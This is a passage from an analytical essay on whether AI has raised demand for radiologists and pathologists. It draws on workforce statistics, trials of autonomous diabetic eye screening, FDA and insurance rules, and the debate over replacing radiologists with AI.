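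American hospital data show a similar rise in scans, but longer stays could explain it without any change in how readily doctors order a CT. AuntMinnie's *Is more reliance on advanced imaging leading to higher workloads?* describes a study in which CT scans per admission, adjusted for the mix of patients, rose by 19.2 percent between 2012 and 2023, and MRI scans by 21.4 percent. Radiology Business' *Radiologists’ inpatient workload increases significantly despite dip in disease severity* describes what seems to be the same study, conducted at a single hospital where CT and MRI were replacing X-rays and ultrasound. The average stay there lengthened by 32 percent, from 5.6 days to 7.4, so patients had roughly 10 percent fewer CT scans per day in hospital even though they had more per admission.

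An increase in scans per patient is consistent with most of the American data. It can happen without radiologists reading scans any faster, it raises their pay, and it leaves patients waiting if hospitals can't hire fast enough. Growth in scanning can also start or stop quickly when medical practice changes, as it did in the United States after 2008.

### Training places and departures

Scarce training places explain why more demand has meant higher pay instead of many more radiologists, but not why demand rose. The 1997 cap on Medicare funding for training applies to every specialty, and radiology programmes still increased their places by a third after 2010.

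Britain's shortage of radiologists isn't due to a lack of interest. There were 11 applicants for each radiology training post in 2025, up from four in 2013, and hospitals have filled at least 99 percent of the posts every year since 2013. If Hinton's forecast deterred any British doctors, it deterred too few to leave many posts empty. In the United States, fewer domestic graduates chose radiology for a while, but the total number of trainees still rose by 23 percent between 2010 and 2024. The radiologist Tonie Reincke told Quiroz-Gutierrez that talk of AI may yet discourage students and worsen the shortage. In that case AI would be raising radiologists' pay by reducing their supply rather than by increasing demand.

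The share of American radiologists leaving each year rose from 1.1 percent in 2014 to 2.0 percent in 2019 and 2.5 percent in 2022, according to the American College of Radiology. The increase began well before the pandemic. With 36,000 radiologists, a rise of 1.4 percentage points means about 500 more departures a year, equal to more than a third of the number who start training each year.

Yet Radiology Business' *Attrition is not a primary driver* reports that Rosenkrantz and Cummings studied departures and found they were not a primary driver of the shortage. The two researchers suggested looking at the small number of new entrants. Their study covered a single period and relied on Medicare claims, so it may understate a trend that built up over eight years. Departures slowed the workforce's growth but didn't stop it, and although they probably pushed up pay, they don't cause doctors to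 order scans.

In Britain retirement will matter more. The Royal College expects 21 percent of consultants to retire within five years. Many are also cutting their hours, and 41 percent now work less than full time. Most of those still work about 31 hours a week.

### How much radiologists use AI

Estimates of AI use depend on what counts as use. Issue Number One reports that 30 percent of American radiologists use AI routinely. Works in Progress reports that 48 percent of radiologists use it at all, but the article names no country, so that figure may not be American. In Britain, 75 percent of departments use some AI and 58 percent use it to help interpret images. But a department counts as a user even if it runs only one program for suspected strokes, so these figures are a poor measure of how many scans AI is used on.

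AI is probably used on well under half of scans, though no survey here measures the share directly. Works in Progress explains that most American programs look for one condition on one type of scan. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60 percent of the programs but only a minority of the scans Americans have. There are few programs for the spine, the thyroid or the blood vessels.

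On generous assumptions, AI could have cut radiologists' total reading time by about 4 percent by 2025. This estimate assumes that 30 percent of radiologists used AI on half their scans and read those scans in 27 percent less time, the average saving in earlier experiments (0.30 × 0.50 × 0.27). Total working time would have fallen by less, because radiologists also do other work.

British departments report even less benefit. Among those that use AI for interpretation, 13 percent say it has reduced their workload, 15 percent say it has increased it, and nearly three quarters have noticed no effect. Among those that use it to draft reports, 24 percent say it has reduced their workload, but only 11 percent of departments have such a tool. Some tools were less than a year old when the College surveyed departments. Still, 70 percent of directors who had tried adding support staff said it raised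 productivity, compared with 28 percent for AI.

### The Jevons reading and the reply to it

The strongest claims that AI caused the rise appear in short summaries. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) says the number of American radiologists is growing because working with AI "made them more effective and thus in demand". According to GRASP Lab, Jack Karsten, a research fellow at Georgetown University, told CNN that AI is increasing both the amount of work radiologists can do and the demand for their services. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that AI tools have helped increase demand by making scans cheaper and faster to produce.

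Deena Mousa's article in Works in Progress has done much to popularize the argument. She explains the survival of the job mainly by software's poor performance in real hospitals, legal barriers, and radiologists' many tasks other than reading scans. She uses the Jevons effect to argue that radiologists might stay busy even if AI became good enough to read scans alone, citing the growth in imaging after film as a precedent. This is a more careful case than her closing line, "the better the machines, the busier radiologists have become", suggests. One reader of the article agreed that the effect should shape expectations about AI and work in general, but thought regulation and payment rules explained radiology better.

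For the Jevons effect to explain the past decade, AI must first have made radiologists faster. Scans must then have become cheaper or quicker to get, and doctors must have ordered so many more that total reading hours rose. American radiologists read almost the same number of exams a day in 2024 as in 2018, which casts doubt on the first step. Even by the study's totals, exams rose 31 percent and the number of radiologists rose 24 percent, so exams per radiologist rose only 6 percent in six years, from all causes.

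The second step also fails for waiting time, because waits got longer. A 4 percent saving could have shortened them sharply in departments with a queue by freeing a little capacity. But the average American outpatient scan took 0.19 days to be read in 2023, more than twice as long as in 2014, and the share read a day or more later rose two and a half times, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Imaging Technology News reports that waits grew another 27 percent in 2024. If efficiency had driven the growth, people should have bought more because the service had become easier to get, so growth during lengthening waits suggests that something else had raised demand.

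The timing doesn't suggest that AI caused the rise in demand either. Radiology Business reports that, in the study of 46 million exams, growth returned to about its earlier rate after the pandemic. If AI had been driving the growth, the rate should have risen as more hospitals bought the software.

A defender of the Jevons reading could answer that AI may have helped even though the number of exams each radiologist reads stayed flat, because scans have become harder to read. In England, complex scans such as CT and MRI rose from 22 to 28 percent of the total between 2019 and 2025. Without AI, radiologists might be reading fewer exams a day and patients might be waiting even longer. Neither flat output nor longer waits rules this out, but it would mean that AI kept delays from reducing demand, which is a weaker claim than that AI caused the rise. If AI cuts reading time by around 4 percent,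 the elasticity of demand with respect to reading time would have to be about 6.5 to account for 31 percent more exams. When hospitals gave up film, the upper limit for the elasticity with respect to waiting time was 0.7.

Figures for British output per radiologist need the same caution. Complex scans grew by 5.9 percent a year from 2020 to 2025 and the number of consultants by 3.9 percent, which implies about 10 percent more scans per consultant over the five years. That may overstate the gain, because the count starts in a pandemic year and hospitals sent many of the extra scans to outside companies. A real gain of about 2 percent a year would stop the British gap from widening, and NHS England's target is 1.9 percent.

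### Two other ways AI could raise demand

AI may be raising demand for radiologists more by speeding up scanning than by helping them read scans. René Vidal, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNN that AI can produce a good MRI image from fewer measurements, so a hospital can scan more patients in the same time. Each scan still takes as long to read, so every additional scan adds to the radiologist's work. This makes it easy to meet the volume condition, which requires the number of scans to grow faster than radiologists' efficiency. Economists would call such software a complement to the radiologist, whatever the elasticity of demand.

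There is some sign in Britain that AI has raised demand for radiologists by speeding up scanning. 41 percent of departments there use AI to help produce images. Of those, 32 percent say it has increased their workload and 16 percent say it has reduced it. The Royal College suggests that faster scanners may be giving radiologists more scans to read. These are directors' impressions, and nobody has yet compared them with counts of scans, but faster scanning is a more plausible way for AI to have raised demand than faster reading.

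Unreliable AI can also create work. Andrew Moriarity, the Michigan radiologist who has to make more decisions because of AI, compares it to early self-driving cars, which needed twice as many people as an ordinary car. A British radiologist told the Royal College that stroke software slows reporting because its findings are often wrong and the report has to explain why. Such errors raise the number of radiologist hours a hospital needs for the same scans, which is close to the opposite of a Jevons effect. This extra work should fade as the software improves.

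### What would settle the question

The best test would be for a large hospital group to give AI to a randomly chosen set of its hospitals a year or two before the others. Researchers could then see whether radiologists at those hospitals read faster, whether waits fell, and whether doctors ordered more scans. To show a Jevons effect, the hospitals with AI would also have to buy more radiologist hours than the rest, including overtime and outside readers. Random selection matters because hospitals that can't find radiologists have the most reason to buy AI software. Without it, hospitals with AI could have more vacancies even if AI caused none of them.

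The hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied comes close to allowing a test of whether AI raised demand for radiologists, because its eight sites began using the lung-clot software at different times. But the three largest sites, which handle 75 percent of the scans, all started in August or September 2019, a few months before the pandemic. A comparison with later sites would have to rely on the remaining quarter of scans. The software also covers only one disease, so its effect on total workload is probably too small to change how many radiologists the system hires.

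Their results so far don't suggest that AI has created a surge of new demand. If quicker diagnosis had encouraged doctors to order scans for patients at lower risk, the share of scans showing a clot should have fallen, but it was 10.11 percent before the software and 10.25 percent afterwards. Experience is another possible cause, besides AI, of the near-doubling in scans per radiologist. Radiologists in the later period averaged 15.8 years since medical school, compared with 13.3 in the earlier period.

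The four nations of the United Kingdom offer a much cruder comparison. Every hospital in Northern Ireland uses AI for something, and none of its clinical directors has seen any effect on workload. Northern Ireland has lost the equivalent of seven full-time consultants since 2020. Scotland has the smallest share of health boards using AI, 38 percent, and its consultant workforce grew by 3 percent a year. This pattern is the opposite of what the Jevons reading would predict, but budgets and recruitment problems could easily produce it.

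Comparing pay between neighbouring hospitals would not show AI's effect on it, because radiologists can move between hospitals or read remotely for several, so higher demand at one would raise pay at the others too. Comparing types of scan could at least show whether demand responds. AI programs are common for strokes and lung cancer and rare for the spine and thyroid, so if AI raises demand, orders for head and chest scans should have grown faster than orders for other scans after hospitals began buying the software. Researchers would still have to allow for new treatments, since a better stroke treatment also gives doctors a reason to order more head scans.

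## What happens when AI reads images without a specialist?

When software reads images without a specialist, specialists lose that work, but they may gain patients if the software finds disease that nobody had noticed. The best evidence comes from eye screening for people with diabetes, where autonomous AI handles most of the normal cases on its own and sends specialists the patients who need them more. The trials don't show that specialists end up with more work, though. In radiology, a doctor still signs nearly every report.

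### Why a doctor still signs

The FDA has separate paths for assistive and autonomous software. Works in Progress explains that the maker of an assistive tool only has to match the performance of tools already on the market, because a physician will read the scan anyway. The maker of an autonomous tool must also show that the tool will reject any scan it can't handle, such as one that is blurry or comes from an unusual scanner.

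The first tool of its kind has the hardest path through FDA review. In 2018, IDx-DR, which looks for eye damage caused by diabetes, became the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. It took the FDA's De Novo route for new kinds of device, which can last more than a year, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*. Its rival iPredict-DR only had to be substantially equivalent to an existing device. That review took about seven months, ending in July 2026, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026). If a company won approval for a program that reads chest X-rays alone, its competitors might be able to use the same shorter route.

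Updating a program has also become easier. Works in Progress says a retrained model needs new approval, but the FDA can now agree to a plan for changes in advance. AuntMinnie's *Qure.ai secures FDA clearance for chest x-ray CAD software* reports that Qure.ai's chest X-ray software, which assists doctors, has such a plan.

Medicare and Medicaid require a physician's final read, so a hospital that let software read scans alone for patients on these programs would lose the fee, even if the software was approved for that use. Eye screening is an exception. Optometry Times (2024) reports that American insurers have a billing code for eye exams that AI reads by itself.

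The hospital would also need insurance. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts, according to Works in Progress, and insurers fear that one faulty program could harm many patients at once. Many policies now cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and the insurer Berkley has a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion". Digital Diagnostics, which makes IDx-DR, addresses this by promising to compensate clinics for the software's mistakes if they followed the FDA's conditions. Makers of radiology software generally disclaim responsibility for the diagnosis, according to the radiologist Rishi Seth. His *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* warns that a hospital using such software without a radiologist could end up in a dispute with the vendor over who was to blame.

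A new payment rule would therefore not be enough to let American hospitals stop using radiologists for these readings. They would also need software that the FDA has approved to work on its own, and someone willing to insure it.

### Autonomous tools in late 2026

The clearest American examples of autonomous reading are in eye screening. iPredict-DR can screen patients automatically in primary care, according to Nordic Life Science's *Revenio's iCare DRSplus powers first FDA-cleared AI screening tool for diabetic retinopathy* (2026). IDx-DR came eight years earlier, although the title calls iPredict-DR the first. iPredict-DR's maker is also seeking clearance to detect glaucoma and other eye diseases, Fierce Biotech reports.

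In American radiology, the closest thing to AI reading images without a specialist is software that drafts a whole report for a radiologist to correct. *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026) describes two such programs for chest X-rays, from Cognita and Aidoc. The FDA has promised both companies closer contact during development, but by June 2026 it had authorized neither program. Some radiology practices were already using them in research studies.

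These drafts can mention thousands of different findings, too many for a company to test one by one. The Stanford radiologist Eun Kyoung Hong, who has evaluated more than ten models of this kind, told Palmer that they are generally weak at measuring and locating findings and can still report findings that aren't there.

Europe has gone further. On September 2, 2026, the Berlin company Vara (2026) announced that its software had received a CE mark, the certificate a medical device needs for sale in the European Union. The certificate allows the software to report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them, but at least one radiologist must read every other mammogram. It covers organized screening, not women who come to a doctor with symptoms. In 2022, the EU had already cleared ChestLink, a program that reads chest X-rays without a radiologist, according to The Verge Today's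 *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*.

Vara's software could cut reading by more than the Swedish trial did. *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports Vara's estimate that about 97 percent of mammograms are normal. Suppose the software cleared half of all mammograms and two people still read each of the rest. Reading would fall by 50 percent, and screening would have to double to fill the readers' time. If only one person read each of the rest, reading would fall by 75 percent, and screening would have to quadruple.

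A programme would still need radiologists in reserve. Vara's monitoring system checks the software's performance and the mammography equipment every day, and switches a site back to full human reading if anything falls outside set limits. A clinic that had let half its radiologists go could then have nobody to read the extra mammograms.

The main evidence for Vara's software comes from using it to support the usual two readers, rather than to read mammograms alone. A company-funded study of more than 460,000 women in Germany found more cancers with that support, according to MedTech Dive. The study doesn't directly show how many cancers a programme would miss if nobody read the mammograms the software classified as normal. Vara says it monitors the software partly because any model's performance can change outside a study. The certificate permits autonomous reading but doesn't require any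 programme to adopt it, and the rollout also depends on each country's guidelines.

At some sites in Stockholm, software from the Korean company Lunit is due to replace the second reader of mammograms, according to Hall (2026) in *The Reading Room Podcast*. A person still reads each mammogram.

British evidence is mostly about accuracy. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites a test of the eye program EyeArt on 30,405 screening episodes in England, where it caught 95.7 percent of the cases that needed referral. In the London and Scottish breast screening studies, AI made no decisions about patients on its own. British hospitals cannot treat any of these results as permission to issue an AI report that nobody has read.

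### The dispute over Mitchell Katz

Mitchell Katz runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States. On March 25, 2026, he told a panel of hospital executives that if hospitals were ready to take on the regulations, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." According to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*, he wanted AI to read mammograms first and radiologists to check only the abnormal ones. He asked the other executives whether there was any reason not to push New York State to allow this. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital with a tight budget, said it would be "a game-changer".

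This would be a bigger change in New York than in Europe, because American mammograms are usually read by one radiologist rather than two. Under Katz's plan, no radiologist would read the normal ones. If the software passed 80 percent of mammograms as normal, screening would have to grow to five times its present volume to keep radiologists' reading hours the same.

Another executive on the panel, David Lubarsky of the Westchester Medical Center network, said that for women not at high risk, a negative result from his network's AI is wrong about three times in 10,000. Most women screened don't have cancer, so even a program that called every mammogram normal would be right more than 99 percent of the time. A better comparison is with radiologists, who find about 60 cancers in 10,000 screened women. If they catch 87 percent of cancers, as in the large American study of computer-aided detection,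 they miss about nine. Missing only three would be a real improvement, but Lubarsky's figure leaves out the women most likely to have cancer, and he gave no figure for false alarms.

Radiologists reacted angrily. Mohammed Suhail, who practises in San Diego, told Radiology Business that letting AI read images alone would immediately lead to patients being harmed and dying. Doctors Council (2026), the union that represents Katz's doctors, said AI should strengthen physicians' judgement rather than replace it. Neither gave data on how the software performs.

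Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's public health system, questioned the savings instead. AuntMinnie's *ARRS* reports his estimate that radiologists' labour makes up less than 1 percent of the system's $9.2 billion budget. Replacing every radiologist would therefore save less than $92 million a year, while the system expects a deficit of $1.2 billion within four years. Brunner is right that the savings would not fix the system's finances, but a public hospital might still want the money.

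His figures also suggest that autonomous reading would do little to increase scanning in Los Angeles. The county's revenue is largely fixed, so extra scans add costs but little income. Autonomous software would probably reduce demand for radiologists there without creating many new scans for the remaining ones to read.

Other radiologists expect their jobs to change. In *Radiologists Respond to CEO Claim of AI Replacing Radiologists* (Hall, 2026), Nicholas Galante hopes for more time for difficult cases and talking to doctors and patients. That depends on whether employers will pay for this time. Marc Succi, a Harvard radiologist, said that airliners can fly almost by themselves but still carry two pilots, and that he would choose the plane with pilots even if he knew the data. If enough patients feel the same way, hospitals may keep radiologists even when software is more accurate.

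Autonomous screening could also lower radiologists' pay without eliminating their jobs. Wendie Berg, a breast radiologist at the University of Pittsburgh, told Hall that many breast centres now pay radiologists according to the scores Medicare assigns to each service, and that radiologists earn most of their points from screening mammograms. If AI read these mammograms instead, radiologists would be left with complex cases and could earn less unless officials or employers changed the formula.

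### How autonomous eye screening works

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This condition, called diabetic retinopathy, can lead to blindness, which early treatment often prevents. In 2018 an FDA official said that about half of people with diabetes did not see an eye doctor every year, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*.

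IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, lets patients have the eye exam at the clinic where they already go for their diabetes. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. An operator with little training takes two photographs of the retina, one centred on the fovea, where vision is sharpest, and one on the optic nerve. The software checks their quality and prompts the operator to retake any that aren't good enough. This takes about ten minutes, and within another minute the software either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

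If the photographs are still too poor after three attempts, the software gives no diagnosis and the patient sees a specialist. The FDA has cleared the software only for people aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The Bangladesh trial also excluded people with persistent blurred vision or earlier retinal surgery. These limits rule out many patients in a specialist clinic, where many already have eye disease. Only 993 of the 2,109 patients with diabetes in the trial were eligible.

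The software caught 87.2 percent of patients with disease and correctly identified 90.7 percent of those without it as disease-free in the 900-patient study that led to its approval, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. Its maker says more than 1,000 American clinics have used it.

### The trial in Bangladesh

Abramoff and colleagues tested the software at an eye hospital in Rangpur that had far more patients than it could treat. The clinic gave no appointments, and staff let patients in according to how busy its three retina specialists were. Between March and July 2022, the researchers randomly picked 51 clinic days to act on the AI's results and 54 to ignore them. All eligible patients had the AI exam. On the days when the results were used, patients with a normal result went home without seeing a specialist. On the other days, everyone saw one.

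The clinic completed 1.59 visits by patients with diabetes per specialist hour on days with AI, compared with 1.14 on days without it, a rise of 40 percent. All of the gain came from the 331 patients whose visits the software completed alone. The specialists themselves saw 1.12 patients with diabetes an hour both with AI (858 in 763 hours) and without it (920 in 819 hours).

The software handled 28 percent of the visits by patients with diabetes, so total visits per hour had to rise by 39 percent to keep the specialists equally busy. They rose that much because other patients were waiting to take the free places. In a clinic without a queue, the same software would have left specialists with less to do.

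The patients the AI referred to specialists also had more severe disease. They scored 2.80 on average on a severity scale, compared with 1.06 for the equivalent patients on days without AI, as we would expect if the AI screened out mostly healthy people. Abramoff and colleagues calculate that, after adjusting for severity, each specialist became 2.65 times as productive. But they applied the 2.80 score to all 858 patients with diabetes the specialists saw, although the AI had referred only 163 of them. The others may have been no sicker than usual, so the real gain was probably much smaller.

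The harder cases did not lead to more treatment. The clinic scheduled an average of 0.61 treatments for diabetic eye disease on days with AI and 0.70 on days without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial shows that autonomous AI can help a crowded clinic finish more visits, but not that it creates more work for specialists. Abramoff has ties to the software's maker, though choosing the days at random makes it harder for them to affect the result.

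### The trial in young Americans

Autonomous screening is more likely to find new patients outside specialist clinics. Wolf, Channa and colleagues tested this in ACCESS, a trial at two diabetes clinics in Baltimore (*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, 2024). They randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 to receive either an AI eye exam during their clinic visit or a referral to an eye-care provider and an explanation of why the exam mattered. Because the FDA had not cleared the software for people this young, a retina specialist also checked every photograph.

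All 81 people in the AI group completed an exam, while 18 of the 82 in the referral group did so within six months (the researchers excluded one person). The software found signs of disease in 25 people, and 16 of them (64 percent) then saw an eye-care provider. Wolf and colleagues compare this follow-up rate with 22 percent in the referral group.

But the total number of visits to eye-care providers hardly changed: 16 with AI and 18 without. In general, AI increases visits only if

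share flagged × share of those who follow up > share who would have gone anyway

In ACCESS, 20 percent of the AI group (0.31 × 0.64) saw an eye-care provider, compared with 22 percent of the referral group, but the patients from the AI group were probably more likely to have the disease. None of the 18 people seen in the referral group had it. In the AI group, the specialist's check implies that about ten of the 25 people the AI flagged had the disease and 15 did not. If those with the disease were as likely to follow up as the others, around six of the 16 who saw a provider had it.

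Getting results on the spot may help persuade patients to follow up. Wolf and colleagues cite studies in which only 5 to 30 percent of patients did so after remote screening, where results usually come later. In another study, follow-up rose from 35 to 72 percent when patients got their results immediately.

### When extra referrals mean more work

Autonomous screening can raise demand for specialists if it finds many untreated patients and treating them takes much longer than examining them. Suppose 1,000 people with diabetes are due for screening and 100 have disease that needs treatment. A specialist needs 15 minutes to examine a patient and three hours to treat one. The software screens everyone, catches 90 of the 100 cases and wrongly flags 135 of the other 900 people.

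| Situation | Specialist hours without AI | Specialist hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Half of people had exams before; everyone flagged follows up | 275 | 326 |
| Half had exams before; 64 percent of those flagged follow up | 275 | 209 |
| Everyone had exams before; everyone flagged follows up | 550 | 326 |
| Half had exams before; the specialist only does exams | 125 | 56 |

In the first case, specialists do 275 fewer exams but treat 40 more people, so their total hours rise by 19 percent. Their hours would fall if treatment took less than about 1.7 hours per patient. If only 64 percent of those flagged follow up, as in ACCESS, treatment would have to take nearly 12 hours per patient before specialists' total hours rose. Repeated injections or surgery could take that long, but another check in a few months would not. A clinic that wants AI to bring in patients may therefore gain more from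 helping people attend their appointments than from using a slightly more accurate program.

False alarms take up 34 of the 326 hours in the first case. They raise demand for specialists, but healthy patients gain little from the extra exam and may have to travel, miss work and worry about going blind. In Bangladesh, the software correctly cleared 84 percent of healthy patients, but about 40 percent of its alarms were false. In a clinic as crowded as that one, each false alarm can also take an appointment from someone who needs treatment.

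Any rise in demand may be largest at first, because the first round of screening finds disease that has built up over years and later rounds mostly find new cases. Earlier treatment may also prevent some operations.

The extra work may not go to the people who lost the exams. In the United States, optometrists do many of the routine diabetic eye exams but usually don't perform retinal surgery, so they could lose patients while retina specialists gain them. People who only grade retinal photographs or screen cervical samples gain nothing from extra treatment, so autonomous AI replaces their work unless screening expands. The same is true of radiologists who only read mammograms, but those who also examine women called back for more tests could regain some of the lost work if AI leads to more recalls.

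## Did pathologists and cell-sample screeners fare alike?

Pathologists and cytotechnologists, who search Pap smears (samples of cells from the cervix) for signs of cancer, often work in the same laboratory but have fared very differently. The number of American pathologists has grown slowly, and practices have trouble hiring enough, while the number of cytotechnologists roughly halved between 2005 and 2018. AI had little to do with either change. Few pathologists use it yet, and cytotechnologists lost work mostly because women needed fewer smears and a different test began to replace the smear.

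### Why pathology is behind radiology

A CT scanner produces a digital image directly, whereas a pathology laboratory produces a glass slide. Before software can analyse the slide, a whole-slide scanner has to take many pictures of it at high magnification and join them into one very large image.

Hospitals that gave up X-ray film no longer had to buy, store or carry it. A pathology laboratory that goes digital still has to cut, stain and mount every piece of tissue, so scanning adds a step and a cost before it brings any benefit. The Royal College of Pathologists' *The pathology workforce* mentions the benefits of reading from home and easier second opinions, and argues that the British government should pay for the equipment centrally, much as it did for digital radiology.

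Most American pathology practices have not switched to scanned slides. In a 2025 survey of 378 practice leaders, 26 percent said they scanned slides, and only 15 percent of all practices used the scans to make the main diagnosis, according to the College of American Pathologists' *How Many Practices are Using Digital Pathology?* (2026). An earlier survey, reported in the College's *CAP Releases 2024 Practice Characteristics Survey*, found 28 percent scanning slides, up from 20 percent in 2022. The drop to 26 percent is well within the margin of error, but there is no sign of rapid adoption.

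AI is rarer still. The American Society for Clinical Pathology's *AI, Staffing Pressures, and a Shifting Workforce* (2025) reports that 17.4 percent of laboratories in a 2024 survey used any AI, and some of that use was in record systems and quality control rather than diagnosis. Most laboratories had seen no change in staffing because of AI. *Surveying the Digital Cytology Workflow in Italy* cites another survey in which scanning was much more common, at 61 percent for tissue samples and 46 percent for loose cells, but only 16 and 13 percent of respondents used AI. AI requires scanners, but many laboratories buy them for other reasons.

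There is also less AI software to buy for pathology than for radiology. By December 2024, pathology accounted for less than 0.5 percent of the AI devices the FDA had approved, compared with 76 percent for radiology, according to *A quantitative study of pathologists' perceptions towards artificial intelligence-assisted diagnostic system*.

### How much time AI could have saved

Studies of AI in pathology usually test one program on one kind of sample. *Enhancing urothelial carcinoma diagnosis with artificial intelligence–integrated urine cytology*, for example, reports that looking for bladder cancer cells in urine is more efficient with AI's help. That may matter a good deal to a laboratory that handles many urine samples, but most pathologists mainly do other work.

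*Rapid and Efficient Screening of Helicobacter pylori in Gastric Samples* tested software that finds a stomach bacterium in biopsy images. With the software and some basic training, a technician and a biotechnologist detected the infection as quickly and efficiently as a pathology resident (a doctor in specialist training). The software could therefore save doctors' time even if it didn't make them faster, because the laboratory could give the search to cheaper staff.

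By a rough upper estimate, AI could have cut the national demand for pathologists' working hours by just under 4 percent by 2025. This assumes that the 15 percent of practices that diagnosed from digital slides all used AI, and that it saved a quarter of their pathologists' hours. A 4 percent rise in cases would offset that saving. More than 15 percent of pathologists may work from digital slides, because academic hospitals scan more than other practices and tend to be large. But a saving of a quarter is very generous for programs that each look for one or two things.

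In Britain, one year of ordinary growth in requests for tissue diagnosis would offset a saving of that size. Requests have risen by about 4.5 percent a year since 2007, according to the Royal College of Pathologists, and that growth began long before laboratories had AI to speed up their work.

### The decline that was a counting error

For several years researchers believed that the number of American pathologists was falling sharply. *Trends in the US and Canadian Pathologist Workforces From 2007 to 2017* (Metter, Colgan and colleagues, 2019) reported a drop from 15,568 to 12,839 in ten years, or 17.5 percent, the largest in any medical specialty. It also reported that new cancer cases per pathologist had risen by 42 percent.

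But the job market looked stable in surveys and job advertisements, and some newly trained pathologists had difficulty finding work. Metter and colleagues suggested that better computer systems and larger laboratories had let fewer people do more work, and that AI might further reduce the need for pathologists.

But the fall had not happened. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) had taken its figures from a register kept by the American Medical Association. *Reevaluation of the US Pathologist Workforce Size* (Robboy, Gross and colleagues, 2020) found that the AAMC counted only four of the register's 15 categories of pathologist. For instance, a pathologist who took further training in blood diseases moved to a new category and dropped out of the count. Since 97 percent of new pathologists now take such further training, the profession seemed to shrink as its members became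 more specialized. The full register listed 21,292 active pathologists in June 2019. Jason Park worked on both papers, and he and his colleagues wrote in the second that "All of us made the same error".

The AAMC then helped to recount pathologists. *Re-evaluation of the methodology for estimating the US specialty physician workforce* (Black-Schaffer, Gross and colleagues, 2024) includes all 15 categories in its preferred count but leaves out doctors who also list a specialty outside pathology. The table compares this count with the other published figures.

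| Source of count | Earlier figure | Later figure | Who is included |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAMC, old method | 15,700 (2004) | 12,400 (2020) | Four of 15 categories |
| Black-Schaffer and colleagues | 17,400 (2004) | 20,400 (2020) | All 15, without doctors who list another specialty |
| American Medical Association register | 18,822 (2011) | 21,292 (2019) | All 15 |

On the corrected count, the number of pathologists grew by 17 percent in 16 years and had passed 21,000 by 2024. If growth was steady, new cancer cases per pathologist rose by about 6 percent between 2007 and 2017 instead of 42 percent. The increase that efficiency had to explain was therefore much smaller than Metter and colleagues thought.

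The AAMC has adopted a new definition in its published data, according to its *Key Findings*, but the old figures still circulate. *The pathology trope*, published in September 2026, repeats the 17.5 percent fall and describes the profession as in sustained decline.

Government employment figures are much lower for another reason. Wagedex's *Physicians, Pathologists Salary* reports an official estimate of 11,110 jobs in May 2025, with average pay of $285,420. That survey covers only wage and salary jobs, so it misses pathologists who own a share of their practice. It is also too imprecise to show a slow trend. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gave a standard error of nearly 10 percent for an earlier estimate of 11,020.

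### Hiring and vacancies

Hiring data suggest that demand has grown faster than the number of pathologists. The College of American Pathologists' *Archives Features Research Revealing Strong Job Market for Pathologists* reports that 55.7 percent of practices tried to hire a pathologist in 2021, up from 45.3 percent in 2017. Openings for new posts also rose, from 95 among 256 practices in 2017 to 175 among 282 in 2021. In 2024, 61 percent of practice leaders planned to hire, and about half of those did not expect to fill every opening.

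The supply of pathologists can't grow quickly to meet demand. About 600 enter the profession each year, and the number of trainees has stayed about the same for two decades. According to Metter and colleagues, first-year training places in radiology rose by 42 percent between 2007 and 2017, while those in pathology fell by 2 percent. Pathologists are also older than other doctors. Black-Schaffer and colleagues found that a quarter were in their sixties in 2020 and only 13 percent were under 40, so retirements could soon cause the decline that the old figures wrongly showed.

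ASCP (2025) cites a projection by HRSA, a federal agency, that the supply of pathologists will fall by 7 percent by 2037 while demand rises by 16 percent. HRSA's *Physician Workforce* (2024) puts supply at 80 percent of demand in that year. The two changes produce that figure (93 divided by 116) only if supply equaled demand at the start, so the projected gap excludes any shortage that already existed. A newer edition puts supply at 84 percent of demand in 2038, according to Becker's *The physician shortage by specialty in 2038*.

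Some practices are cutting staff for financial reasons, and a forecaster who saw only the cuts could easily blame AI. In the College of American Pathologists' *CAP members, access new pathology leaders survey results*, 71 percent of practices say lower payments have hurt them over the past two years. Of those, 18 percent, or about 13 percent of all practices, have reduced the number of pathologists.

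AABB's *ASCP Publishes Results of 2024 Vacancy Survey* (2025) gives a vacancy rate of 28.5 percent in anatomic pathology, the part of the laboratory that examines tissue. The survey measures shortages of laboratory staff, including those who prepare the slides, so the rate is weak evidence of demand for the doctors who read them.

In Britain, histopathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue, has more applicants than training posts, as radiology does. The Royal College of Pathologists (2025) counted 985 applications for 104 posts. It puts consultant vacancies at 12 percent, though that figure dates from 2018. In 2023–24, hospitals could not take up as many as 20 part-funded training posts because they lacked the money for their share of the salaries.

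Pathology is a useful check on the claim that AI raised demand for radiologists, because it uses far less AI. Both specialties have shortages and slow training, and between 2011 and 2017 average pay rose by 29 percent for pathologists and 27 percent for radiologists. Federal projections for 2038 show a slightly larger shortage in pathology than in radiology. Ageing patients, more cancer and more tests per patient can evidently produce a shortage of diagnosticians without AI.

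### How cervical screening changed

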